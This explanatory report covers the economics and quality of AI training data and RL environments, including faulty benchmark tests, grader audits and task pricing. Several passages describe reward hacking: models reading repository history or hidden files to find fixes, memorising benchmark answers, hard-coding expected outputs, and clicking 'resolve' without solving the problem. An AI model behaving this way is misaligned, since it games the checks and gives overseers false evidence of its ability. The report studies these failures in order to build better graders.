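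Its accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics that the same judge wrote itself. On safety questions, human rubrics were clearly better, at 92.5% against 83.8%. The method needs no human rubrics, but it learned from 36,591 pairs of answers in a dataset called HelpSteer3. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the labels in that dataset come from majority votes by people. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced writing rubrics with choosing between answers, which people still have to do but which takes less time per item. Some of *RubricBench*'s questions also come from HelpSteer3. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the method may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of question.

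### AI judges and AI feedback

Once a rubric exists, AI can apply it very cheaply. *Autorubric* (2026) used an AI judge to score a model's answers against expert-prepared criteria throughout a short training run, for about $12. The model's average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This small gain is probably overstated, because the same 81 prompts were used to pick the best version of the model.

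AI judges are not fully reliable. In *RubricBench*, they chose the wrong answer about 15% of the time, even with the best human-written rubrics. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but still preferred it because of its explanation. In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts agreed with about 90% of AI judges' assessments of 100 pieces of writing, but they were reviewing the judges' scores and reasoning, which probably made them more likely to agree.

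A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in a one-off test, because training reinforces them. *MintAct* (2026) describes a fully automatic system that has this risk. Agents generate imitation phone and desktop programs with about 16,300 tasks, and an AI judge checks whether each task is complete and supplies the reward.

AI feedback replaces human preference ratings in a similar way. A model picks the better of two answers, and the developer trains on its choices. Constitutional AI (2022) was an influential early example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the trained model learns, and says many systems keep some human supervision for this reason. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes collecting many cheap AI ratings and using fewer human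 ones to correct their bias, which worked better than simply mixing the two. A lab using this method could buy far fewer human ratings, but it would still need some.

### Does checking stay expensive?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because people have limited time. The paper predicts a "sandwich" in which people state the aim, machines do the work and people verify the result. Applied to training data, the theory implies that experts will stop writing examples and check them instead.

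The strongest evidence on which steps can be automated comes from coding pipelines. SWE-smith makes a task for a few cents, but *SWE-rebench*'s automatic check for unfair tests does only modestly better than guessing. More than a quarter of LegoEnv's environments were unsolvable before repair. DeepSeek's quality control rejected 170 of about 200 tasks that its own engineers had supplied. DeepSeek has also brought in more experts to define good pre-training data, while its software sorts the data.

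DeepSeek has also automated much of the checking, which is the strongest evidence against the theory. Its inspection agents find faults, its repair agents fix them, and every training run produces more rollouts that can reveal a bad task. Where a program can check for success, as with the trip planner, verification costs almost nothing. Applying an expert's rubric also costs little.

Deciding what to check for is the expensive part. In *RubricBench*, the same AI judge became far more accurate when people wrote the criteria, which they did without looking at any answers. Experts therefore seem to be moving from writing answers to writing standards. Having them check AI drafts may save less than it appears to, since the reviewers in Schroeder's study were no faster and tended to agree with the AI.

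Experts' time may be better spent comparing answers than writing grading standards. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote answers at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers either scored the answers against rubrics written by other lawyers or chose the better of two answers. The rankings from comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.91, and those from rubrics at 0.15. The gap was smaller for single judgements, where comparisons favoured the answer intended to be better 67% of the time and rubrics did so 54% of the time. Comparisons took less than half as long, and they also worked better than rubrics when AI models did the grading.

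The study tested only one set of rubrics and created its quality levels by giving the same model different instructions, so the result may not hold for other legal work. It also measured grading rather than training. If comparisons prove better for training too, labs will want many short judgements from many lawyers, which a marketplace can supply more easily than a small permanent team.

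## What counts as good training data and how it is measured

A lab that collects many short judgements from lawyers still has to combine them and check whether the result is correct. Buyers of training data use "good" to mean at least five things: workers agree with each other, the answers are correct, a model cannot get a high score without doing the task properly, the difficulty suits the model, and training on the data improves the model.

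A dataset can have one of these properties and lack another. Three workers may all label a minibar charge "meals" even though company policy excludes it, so their labels agree but are wrong. A program can perfectly check the answer to 17 + 25, but a current model gets it right every time, so training on it doesn't improve the model. A customer-service task can be realistic and suitably hard, yet be scored in a way that gives full marks to a model that closes the complaint without solving it.

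### Agreement and majority votes

Agreement among workers is the cheapest property to measure because it requires no answer key. The vendor can also use it to settle on an answer by keeping the one most workers chose.

Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, so asking one worker would be more accurate and cheaper for the vendor.

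| Each worker is right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The agreement rate alone does not show which row of the table a vendor is in. Two workers who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of the questions, because they are both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. Two workers who are each right 30% of the time also agree on 58%. To tell these cases apart, a vendor has to mix in questions whose answers it already knows.

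The calculation also assumes that workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose that all workers give the same wrong answer to one question in five, for example because they miss the sarcasm in it, and that each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each worker is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is then right 76.6% of the time, only slightly below the 78.4% for independent mistakes. But adding more workers can never raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, whereas with independent mistakes it would approach 100%. The questions that everyone gets wrong also look like the most reliable part of the dataset, because everyone agrees on them.

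In hard mathematics, a majority vote can overrule the one person who knows the answer. If a specialist who is right 70% of the time votes with two generalists who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 49.6% of the time. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge to test AI models, also found that only one reviewer may know the fact that settles a dispute.

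A poem has no correct rating for votes to converge on, and two good readers may disagree about its quality for sound reasons. A vendor that discards items raters disagree on will therefore tend to keep the obvious ones.

### When workers secretly use AI

Workers are much more likely to make the same mistakes when they secretly pass their questions to a chatbot. If three contractors paste the same question into the same model, the vendor is paying three people for variations on one answer. Their answers will agree closely, so a majority vote will correct very little.

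Labellers' use of language models to do their work predates the market for experts. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was only a few dozen summaries, and summarising is one of the easiest tasks to give a chatbot.

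A more recent New Scientist investigation found that many people who train leading models use chatbots such as ChatGPT for their tasks, against company rules, according to *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an article on an Albanian technology site. A forum user, Infrapink, reposted passages that probably come from the same investigation. In them, a worker identified as Alice feels "not in the slightest" guilty and says that only the sloppiest users get caught, because anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

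Another worker, called Bob, secretly used AI on Scale's platform Outlier, which then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. A program called Hubstaff captured workers' screens at random intervals, and Bob checked the screenshots for chatbots. Bob said managers wavered between mildly tolerating AI use and banning it outright. Both workers' accounts are anonymous, and two accounts can show how workers avoid detection but not how many do.

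Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), the internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors. Pasting a task into any of these tools could send confidential material to another company, which may be why detectors are banned too.

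Using AI to make finished tasks like Mechanize's is not a fault in itself. But a customer who buys ratings is paying for a particular person's judgement, and cannot tell from a rating whether a lawyer or a chatbot made it. The customer could get ChatGPT's opinion directly for far less than a lawyer's fee. Undisclosed AI use is therefore a greater danger to vendors that sell judgements than to those that sell tasks with a testable grader.

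### Expert answers that turn out to be wrong

Outsiders can rarely audit the data that labs buy, because it is private. The best substitute is to audit public benchmarks, many of which experts wrote or reviewed in much the same way as the private data. The quality of these benchmarks is often poor.

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* against published literature. It found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who first reviewed the questions had spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

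Phan and colleagues report lower figures. Expert reviewers disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure is 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed. A vendor could report any of these numbers as its error rate, so a buyer has to ask how many reviewers saw each item and how many had to object for it to count as disputed.

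*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Chinese company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models tried to solve it eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions, or 27%, unchanged. For another 1,143, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs, and a third group chose between them or combined them. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for example because experts could not agree or the reviewers lacked the necessary knowledge.

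The reviewers passed a question only if they saw no serious ambiguity, and many of the uncertain ones may be sound, so these figures do not mean that 73% of the answers were wrong. Still, eight leading models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30–40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. Part of the gain could come from the use of AI models in the review, which may have drawn attention to errors that models can detect. Wrong answers in a benchmark make a model look worse than it is, and if they were used in reinforcement learning, they would penalise the model for correct answers.

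One reason for so many errors is that Phan and colleagues accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answer keys, an error rate of 5%. A model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter removes those 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions, because the model's answers never match the wrong keys. The error rate among the remaining 240 is 21%. Any vendor that picks tasks because models fail them concentrates its own mistakes in the same way, even if its experts are very careful.

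### Tests that fail correct work

The same selection effect appears in programming tasks, where a set of tests serves as the answer key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from Python projects on GitHub. In each task, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each of which three software engineers had reviewed independently.

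OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were likely to be faulty. But the 82 tasks alone are 16% of the full set, and all of them had passed the earlier review by three experts.

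In 49 tasks, the tests are too strict about how the solution is written. In one, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a correct program that uses another name crashes. In 26 tasks, the tests check for work the model was never asked to do. For example, one bug report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The other seven tasks have various problems.

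OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. It later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose description called for one space while the hidden test expected two.

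In this audit, the agents found most of the problems the engineers found, but missed many tests that were too lenient. The engineers named leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. A small company that relies on agents for checking would probably catch tests that wrongly fail good work more often than tests that wrongly pass bad work.

Both benchmarks consist of tasks mined from old code, and such tasks may be faulty more often than those that specialists write from scratch. Mechanize says thorough repair of graders distinguishes its tasks from those in such benchmarks, but only its customers can check this.

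### Tests that pass bad work

Lenient tests are harder to notice because they produce good scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit, done with help from the AI model Claude, of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. For example, one task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another project once had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark uses the project's tests from that time, so a model had to reproduce the bug to pass.

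The scores on SWE-Bench Pro also suggest that models pass some broken tasks. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but no model could score more than 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Models must be passing some of these tasks because the tests are lenient, or because the models infer the hidden requirements or have memorised the original fix.

OpenAI found clear signs that GPT-5.2 relied on memory in the older benchmark. The model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the bug report did not, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

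In training, a model can also find the answer inside the environment. A coding task often starts from an old version of a program, and if the vendor leaves the program's later history in the container, the model can look up the fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a standard setup that left this history visible. The researchers removed the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to cheat.

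Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, gives the buyer's view in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. She writes that faulty environments add random noise, but can also ruin a training run, force the lab to throw the vendor's work away and teach a model the wrong habits. For example, a coding model may learn to write the expected outputs directly into the program, and a support model may learn to click "resolve" as fast as possible.

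Some faults mislead a model even when it is not cheating. In one of her examples, a simulated sales program shows information that is several minutes old when the program is busy. The model acts sensibly on that information, receives a low score, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. An environment may also carry changes over from one attempt to the next, so the model gets credit or blame for something it did not do.

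She advises reading many transcripts and recording whether the model or the environment caused each failure. If the environment caused failures in more than 5% of attempts, the lab should fix it before training. Even at 5%, about a third of groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one spoiled attempt (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%). She therefore wants environments to report errors immediately, so that the lab can exclude those attempts. The article's introduction also mentions vendors who do not read transcripts or employ experts in the field, and environments in which the model notices that it is being tested.

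A buyer can test a grader by giving it solutions of known quality. The grader should accept several correct solutions written in different ways, and reject an empty submission, a half-finished one and a deliberate cheat. It should also give the same work the same score every time. These checks are much cheaper than a training run, but they only catch the kinds of cheating that someone has thought of.

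### Difficulty depends on the model

Even with a fair grader, a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

If a task has a pass rate of 2%, the chance that 64 independent rollouts all fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so the chance of at least one success is about 73%. With 128 rollouts it is about 92%, and with eight only 15%. A lab that ran groups of eight would learn nothing from this task 85% of the time but would still pay for the computing.

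The same numbers make quality control harder for the vendor. If the vendor ran 1,000 tasks 64 times each, and every task had a true pass rate of 2%, about 270 would show no success and look exactly like broken tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with no successful runs may be impossible, unless another worker has solved it without seeing the answer.

Hard tasks also make cheating more dangerous. If one rollout in 64 succeeds, the average score is about 0.016. GRPO compares each rollout with this average. The success is 0.984 above it and each failure only 0.016 below, so the success has by far the largest influence on the model of any single rollout. If it came from copying a hidden file, the model mainly learns to copy hidden files. Someone should therefore read the rare successes on hard tasks with special care.

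Labs also want tasks of varying difficulty. One person suggested to Barber and Denain a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it begins to solve some that it previously always failed. Once the pass rate on a task reaches about 70%, the lab might replace the task with a harder one. Pass-or-fail scores still vary considerably at that rate, with a variance, *p*(1 − *p*) for pass rate *p*, of 0.21, compared with a maximum of 0.25 at 50% and only 0.02 at 2%. Labs that drop the task probably do so because the model has little left to learn from it.

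A pass rate depends on both the task and the model. The same task can be impossible for one customer's model, useful for another's and too easy for next year's. A vendor's statement that its tasks have a 5% pass rate means little unless the vendor also specifies the model, the number of attempts, and the tools and time the model had.

### Whether the model improves

The most direct test of training data is to train a model on it. A lab can train two copies of the same model with the same amount of computing, adding the purchased tasks to only one, and then compare them on problems that neither has seen. Labs care most about this result, but it is expensive to obtain and easy to misread.

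Small differences may be due to chance, as with three of the four ways of planting bugs that Yang and colleagues compared. The value of a dataset also depends on what the model has already learned and on the rest of its training data. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should build on common skills rather than be unrelated. A thousand tasks that each pass inspection may still add little to training if they are all slight variations on one expense report.

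The choice of benchmark matters just as much. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* offers ready-made datasets with "published gains on public benchmarks", including coding tasks in the same format as SWE-bench. Such gains are a better sign of good data than an agreement rate, but a model's score may also rise because it has learned the benchmark's format or seen its answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

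The score during training is even weaker evidence, because it comes from the grader whose quality is in question. According to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, this score can rise while the model's behaviour becomes less useful. Chen's story about labs that trained on bad data for months while their metrics improved would fit this pattern. To detect the problem early, a lab needs tests that the vendor did not write and has never seen.

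### How to compare the two kinds of company

Customers' stories about vendors are poor evidence for either business model. Robert Sun, a founding engineer at the warehouse robotics company Dexterity, told The Information that labels from Scale had seemed almost AI-generated. Dexterity later switched to Segments, a smaller company. But Segments passes much of its labelling work on to other companies and also sells software that lets customers label images themselves, so the switch is weak evidence on whether a small team of experts does better than a marketplace.

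The audits do not resolve this question either, because they cover mined code and questions from volunteers, and each used its own definition of a fault. A fair experiment would give several marketplaces and several small expert companies the same order, such as tasks that teach a model to prepare company accounts, with the same budget, deadline and list of skills. It would need several companies of each kind because a test of only Mercor and Mechanize, for example, would mostly compare those two companies.

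Accountants who did not know where the tasks came from would then examine a random sample. They would solve some tasks without seeing the answers, and test each grader with correct, incomplete and dishonest work. The study would need 200 tasks from each kind of company to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fault rates of 10% and 20%. The sample should also include tasks that models pass, because an audit of failures alone would miss most lenient graders.

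Next, the lab would train copies of one model on each company's tasks, repeat each run several times to measure chance variation, and train another copy without the new data. A third party would write the final test. The lab should compare the results twice, once with equal numbers of tasks and once with as many as each company could produce within the budget. A marketplace might provide a better dataset than a small company even if its individual tasks are worse, because it can deliver many more of them.

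Finally, the companies would have to record how long each person worked on a task and which steps the agents did. Otherwise, if the small companies won, nobody could tell why. The experiment should cover a field such as law as well as accounting, where a program can check many of the totals. A lab that already buys from both kinds of company could run a rough version with data it owns, though it would have little reason to share the results with its competitors.

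## What a training task is worth paying for

Labs usually pay $200–2,000 per task, according to several people Barber and Denain interviewed for their January 2026 article. A price of $20,000 is possible but rare, and limited to especially complex software tasks.

The environment can cost much more than a task. Kourabi and Patel report that a simple copy of a website, such as a food delivery site, costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One person told Barber and Denain of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. In *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, andersonbcdefg mentions still higher prices for copies of Salesforce and the project-management program Linear, from hundreds of thousands of dollars to occasionally millions. The cost per task is much smaller, because many tasks can share one environment. If a $300,000 copy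 of Slack supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each, while a $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100.

Prices also depend on whether the vendor may sell the same product to others. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use. Selling copies of a task therefore earns a vendor more only if it expects to find more than four or five buyers.

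The most recent prices come from China. In early November 2026, 虎嗅网 reported quotes of 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–450) for a record of a real user's actions in an app, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of a complete work process. These products differ slightly from tasks with graders, but their prices fall almost entirely within the range that Barber and Denain found.

According to the same article, vendors base their quotes on what the experts normally earn and how long the work takes. The price rises with the length of the rubric, which can have more than a hundred criteria. If an expert earns $150 an hour, as in the earlier example of corporate law tasks, and the vendor keeps a third of the price, $2,000 pays for about nine hours of the expert's time.

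A high price does not guarantee that anyone spends those hours. Later in November, 虎嗅网 described a five-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, leaving 1.5–3 yuan (less than 50 cents) per item. The first 5% were carefully labelled and the other 95% were padding. Large buyers now test each supplier's data by training with and without it, and permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help.

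### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

Vendors base their quotes on the cost of labour, but Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize estimate what a task is worth from what a lab spends on computing to train on it. In August 2025 they used this approach to predict that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models.

Their first premise is the length of a rollout, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rollout on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified averaged about 20,000 tokens, but Mechanize was already seeing about 100,000 on the hardest training tasks. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected about 500,000 tokens a year later.

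The essay's second premise is that each token costs the lab what a customer would pay for it, because a lab that uses its computers for training gives up the chance to sell their output. The AI company xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for its model Grok 4, so by this measure a rollout of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50.

Third, the essay assumes 64 rollouts per task, a number it takes from the training of DeepSeek's R1. One training run therefore costs

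500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts = $480

per task. Labs also reuse tasks in experiments and later training runs. With five uses, the total is $2,400.

The last premise is that data and computing are complementary, meaning each is worth more when the lab has enough of the other. A lab that spends $2,400 on computing for a task but only $100 on the task itself would waste most of the computing. The essay concludes that labs should spend similar amounts on both, and that the price of a task should rise with the computing it uses.

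### How much computing a task uses

The $2,400 is the product of four numbers, so halving any one of them halves the result. The table keeps the 64 rollouts and five uses fixed, and varies rollout length and token price.

| Tokens per rollout | Price per million tokens | One rollout | One training run | Five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (the essay's forecast) | $15 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
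| 100,000 (its figure for August 2025) | $15 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $5 | $2.50 | $160 | $800 |
| 100,000 | $5 | $0.50 | $32 | $160 |
| 2,000,000 | $5 | $10.00 | $640 | $3,200 |

The public price probably overstates the cost, because it includes a profit margin and covers more than electricity and chips. A lab loses the full $15 only if it is short of computing capacity and has customers waiting to buy the output at that price. If some of its computers would otherwise be idle, training on them costs much less. If the real cost is a third of the public price, the total falls to $800.

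On the other hand, the calculation covers only the text the model produces. The lab also needs computing power to update the model's weights after the rollouts and to run any AI model that grades them. Rollouts may also grow longer than the essay's estimate. At two million tokens each, the total is above $2,400 even at the lower price.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for the computing used on a difficult software task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. At those prices, Mechanize's 320 rollouts (64 in each of five uses) would cost $32 to $320. If labs spent as much on a task as on its computing, most tasks would cost less than $200, the bottom of the usual range.

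A commenter on the post argues that the estimate is too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, because a lab would want about 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts each. Those 10,000 rollouts would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at $0.10 to $1 each. But a lab normally trains on many tasks at once, so the rollouts would be spread across them. Labs also have little reason to repeat one task that often, since they may drop it once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

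### When a better task pays for itself

Even with uncertain costs, the essay is right that bad tasks waste computing. Suppose a lab can choose between a $200 task with a 30% chance of being faulty and a $1,000 task with a 5% chance. If the lab spends $2,400 on computing per task, each sound task costs $2,600 ÷ 0.7 = $3,714 from the cheap supplier and $3,400 ÷ 0.95 = $3,579 from the expensive one, so the expensive supplier is slightly cheaper overall. If computing costs only $160 per task, the cheap supplier is much cheaper, at $514 per sound task against $1,221. The two suppliers cost the same when the lab spends about $2,040 on computing per task.

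This example assumes that a faulty task is useless but harmless. A task that teaches a model to cheat does damage, which strengthens the case for paying more. The lab could try to remove faulty tasks before training, but it may take 64 rollouts just to show that a hard task is solvable, as many as Mechanize assumes for a whole training run.

How a lab should split its spending between tasks and computing depends on how much better a task becomes when the lab pays more for it. The two are complements, but that does not mean the lab should spend equally on them. Tyres and cars are perfect complements, yet people spend less on a Ferrari's tyres than on the car.

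A simple model makes this precise. A lab has a budget *B*, pays *p* for each task and spends *c* on the computing to train on it, so it can afford *B* / (*p* + *c*) tasks. If the model learns an amount *v*(*p*) from each task, the lab's total gain is

*B* × *v*(*p*) / (*p* + *c*).

Let *e* be the percentage by which learning rises when the price rises by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, the gain is greatest at

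*p* = *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

| A task at twice the price teaches | *e* | Best price if computing costs $2,400 | Best price if computing costs $800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% more | 0.1 | $267 | $89 |
| 15% more | 0.2 | $600 | $200 |
| 41% more | 0.5 | $2,400 | $800 |

Spending should therefore be equal only if the model learns about 41% more from a task at twice the price. Nobody has published measurements of *e*, and it probably varies by field. A few more hours of checking might greatly improve a legal rubric but add little to a mathematics problem with a known answer. The formula also assumes that tasks do not overlap in what they teach and that the lab can buy as many as it wants.

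The formula does support the claim that prices should rise with computing costs. If rollouts become five times as expensive and *e* stays the same, the best price also rises fivefold. Mechanize's argument is therefore a better guide to the direction of prices than to their level.

### The forecast a year later

Erdil and colleagues expected prices to reach a few thousand dollars per task by about August 2026. In January, five months into the forecast period, $2,000 was still the top of the usual range. Foody's later example of a legal task also cost $2,000, and the Chinese quotes from November are lower. The forecast was probably too high for a typical task. It may have been right about the hardest software tasks at the leading American labs, but their contracts are private and nobody has published a survey like Barber and Denain's since.

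The essay also predicted that labs would move away from tasks that software generates in bulk, but DeepSeek has trained on tens of thousands of tasks from automated pipelines. A lab that generates its own tasks can also buy a few expensive ones for skills that the generated tasks cannot teach.

Total spending is a weak test of the argument, because most of a lab's computing has nothing to do with the tasks it buys. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expected labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. A leading lab spends far more on computing, in the billions, but it could still be spending equal amounts on purchased tasks and on training with them.

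### What an engineer's week costs

Whether a small company can make such tasks at a profit depends on its costs. Mechanize advertises a job open to new graduates, *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, with a base salary of $300,000 plus equity and bonuses. If an employee makes one task a week, or about 48 a year, each task costs $6,250 in base pay ($300,000 ÷ 48), more than three times the top of the usual price range. The best performers can earn more in bonuses than in salary, which would raise the pay per task above $12,500 unless they also finish more tasks.

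A task costs more than the engineers' pay. If 25 engineers make 1,200 tasks a year and the company's ten other employees earn $200,000 on average, those employees add about $1,700 to the cost of each task. Testing the task with 60 rollouts, as in the expense example, adds $450 at Mechanize's estimate of $7.50 each. With benefits, rent, bonuses and the engineers' use of coding agents, a reasonable guess for the total is $10,000 per task. This guess is based on public job details and round numbers, not Mechanize's accounts.

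The company can cover this cost by charging more, selling each task to several labs, or building tasks faster. The table shows the break-even price per buyer if an engineer's week costs $10,000.

| Tasks per engineer per week | One buyer | Three buyers | Five buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $3,333 | $2,000 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $1,667 | $1,000 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $667 | $400 |

A company that makes one task a week and charges the usual prices would need five customers for every task to break even, but most environment startups have no more than three. Charging more for exclusive use could solve this problem if $2,000 is the non-exclusive price, because an exclusive buyer would then pay $8,000–10,000, roughly enough to break even. If $2,000 is already the exclusive price, non-exclusive copies would sell for only $400–500 each, and the company would need at least 20 buyers for every task.

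By Mechanize's argument, selling each task only once would not cover the company's costs. A lab that spends $2,400 on computing for a task should, by the essay's reasoning, pay about the same for the task itself, which is less than half of the engineer's base pay. Mechanize would need at least three such buyers to cover the salary and five to cover the full $10,000. Alternatively, the computing would have to cost about four times what the essay predicts.

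Hiring contractors would not necessarily be much cheaper. OpenTrain's *RL Environment Developer*, an advertisement for part-time contract work, offers $50–150 an hour, or $2,000–6,000 for a 40-hour task. Mechanize's base salary comes to about $156 an hour, only slightly above the top of OpenTrain's hourly range. The tasks that labs buy for $200–2,000 must therefore take far less than a week, or come from vendors that sell several copies. For both marketplaces and small companies, the cost of a task depends more on the hours it takes than on the type of contract.

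Agents could reduce those hours. If they did so much of the checking that an engineer could finish two tasks a week, three buyers paying $1,667 each would be enough. But competitors can use the same agents, so part of the saving would probably go to the labs as lower prices. *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup* expects many unemployed computer science graduates to enter the business with Claude's help, and notes that the company Prime Intellect hosts a collection of free environments.

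Vendors also have to sell their copies quickly because, andersonbcdefg argues, data becomes almost worthless once models have learned the skill it teaches. Selling an existing customer more data of the same kind is difficult too. According to 虎嗅网, labs rework the data they buy and may turn 100,000 items into 300,000, so a vendor that has covered one branch of law has to move on to another.

### Google's deal with Mechanize

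Mechanize found a way to earn money that did not depend on the price of a task. In August 2026 Google was discussing paying about $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology and to hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report based on four unnamed people. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, describes the deal as a possible shortcut to better coding models for Google. On 12 September, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the deal, again citing Business Insider. Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August.

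At $2,000 each, $1.5 billion would buy 750,000 tasks. Mechanize would need more than 600 years to make that many at 1,200 a year. Google was evidently paying for something else, such as the staff's knowledge of how coding models fail and the software they use to build tasks. The final price may differ from the sum under discussion, but even a tenth of that sum would be far more than the company could have earned by selling tasks at ordinary prices for a few years. Investors may therefore reasonably fund a small expert company that loses money on every task if they think a lab will eventually want the whole team.

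## Pay, security and legal status of the people who do the work

Mechanize's engineers, the professionals on Mercor's projects and the labellers at outsourcing firms all make training data, but the best paid earn about a hundred times as much as the worst paid. Mechanize advertises a base salary of $300,000. In *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, Perrigo (2025) recalls his earlier finding that some contract workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.50 an hour for removing harmful posts from Meta's platforms. Full-time work at that rate pays $3,120 a year. The posts were later used to try to train software to do the same job.

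Pay on the marketplaces varies almost as widely. In January 2026 Mercor advertised contracts at $10 to $150 an hour and put its average at $86, according to Fortune (2026). A few specialists earn $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

| | Workers at outsourcing firms | Contractors on marketplaces | Salaried task designers |
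|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | As little as $1.50 an hour | Mostly $10–150 an hour, rarely up to $1,000 | $300,000 a year plus bonuses and equity at Mechanize |
| Predictability | Work can dry up for weeks | Projects can end without notice | Regular salary |
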